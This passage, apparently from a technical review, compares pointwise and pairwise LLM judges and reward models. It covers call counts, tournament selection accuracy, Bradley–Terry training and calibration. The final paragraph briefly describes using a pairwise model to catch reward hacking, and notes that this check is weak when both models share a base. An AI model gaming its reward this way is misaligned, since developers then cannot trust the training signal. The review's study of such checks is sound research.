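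This comparison doesn't test class imbalance, because each pair contributes one winner and one loser, which keeps the classifier's training labels balanced. Those labels also don't record whether an answer is correct. The better of two wrong answers counts as a positive, so a score above zero means an answer would probably beat a typical opponent. A pointwise loss can teach a judge when to accept an answer only if its labels show which answers are acceptable.

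Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better judges than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. Comparing across prompts also links the prompts' offsets, so only one constant remains free. The experiments could not measure this second benefit because each judge chose among responses to a single prompt.

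### The cost of comparing every pair

A pointwise judge needs n calls to score n answers, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. The last column below is for a judge that compares each pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

| Answers | Score each alone | Find one winner | Compare every pair | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 | 240 |
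| 64 | 64 | 63 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Each pairwise call is also longer, since the judge reads two answers. Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 calls, and the judge reads each answer 15 times. A pointwise judge could use the same 120 calls to score each answer seven times and average the results. Comparing pairwise judging with that average would be fairer than comparing it with a single pointwise score.

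Compute grows quadratically with the number of answers only when a model has to process two answers together. A scoring head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss processes each answer once, and subtracting the scores takes almost no compute. For squared differences, *Pointwise or Pairwise* uses an identity that avoids listing the pairs. If eⱼ is the error on answer j and ē is the average error, the sum of (eⱼ − eₖ)² over all pairs equals n times the sum of (eⱼ − ē)² over the n answers.

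*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of 16 generated driving videos, which makes 120 comparisons for each vehicle in each frame. But a large vision network encodes each image on its own, and only a small network compares the encodings, so the large network can run only once per image. A language model that reads two answers together and writes a critique has to run for every pair.

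When only the winner matters, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares the first two answers, keeps the better one, and compares it with each next answer in turn, for n − 1 comparisons in total. With so few comparisons, one mistake can eliminate the best answer. Suppose one of 16 answers is correct, and the judge prefers it to any wrong answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the order is random, this method selects the correct answer only about 46% of the time. A knockout tournament also takes 15 comparisons, but it selects the correct answer 66% of the time because that answer has to win only four of them. Comparing every pair and counting wins would find it more than 90% of the time. V1-Infer falls between a knockout and a full comparison.

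*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate comparisons by using a judge that reads all the answers at once and gives its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking in one output. This suits GRPO, which needs a reward for every answer in a group. But according to *IRPM* (2026), scores from this kind of judge can shift when the set of candidates changes, so they are a poor standard for accepting single answers.

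### Training on pairs and scoring answers alone

A judge trained on pairs can still score one answer at a time. Scoring heads trained with the Bradley–Terry loss already do this. *IRPM* extends the idea to judges that write an evaluation before giving a score, because preference data are plentiful and numerical ratings are expensive.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge that evaluates each answer separately. Its reward compares the score from each evaluation with the other answer's average score, much as PD-GRPO does for image judges. Training alternates between the judge and a second model that writes the grading criteria, or rubric. While the judge is held fixed, the second model is rewarded for concise rubrics that help the judge rank the preferred answer higher. *PaTaRM* (2025) similarly rewards separate evaluations based on whether they agree with the known preference, and adapts its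 criteria to each case.

These hybrids take no more compute to run than other pointwise judges, and an answer's position can't raise its score. But rewards based only on order don't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so the scores can drift. A fixed scale and a KL penalty limit how far.

Bai and colleagues deal with this by training in two stages. Their judge of generated images first learns from about 48,000 examples with scores calibrated by human experts, then from about 4,000 preference pairs. The first stage gives the scores an absolute meaning, and the second makes the judge better at separating similar images. This order suits a developer who needs both acceptance decisions and fine comparisons, provided the second stage doesn't undo the calibration. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure calibration, so the developer should also check the acceptance threshold on labelled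 examples after the second stage.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of chatbots already in public use, uses a pointwise model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. It adds a pairwise model, which takes both responses as input together, only for evaluation, partly to catch reward hacking. The pairwise model can catch reward hacking only where its mistakes differ from the pointwise model's. Both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same preference data, so they may make some of the same mistakes.
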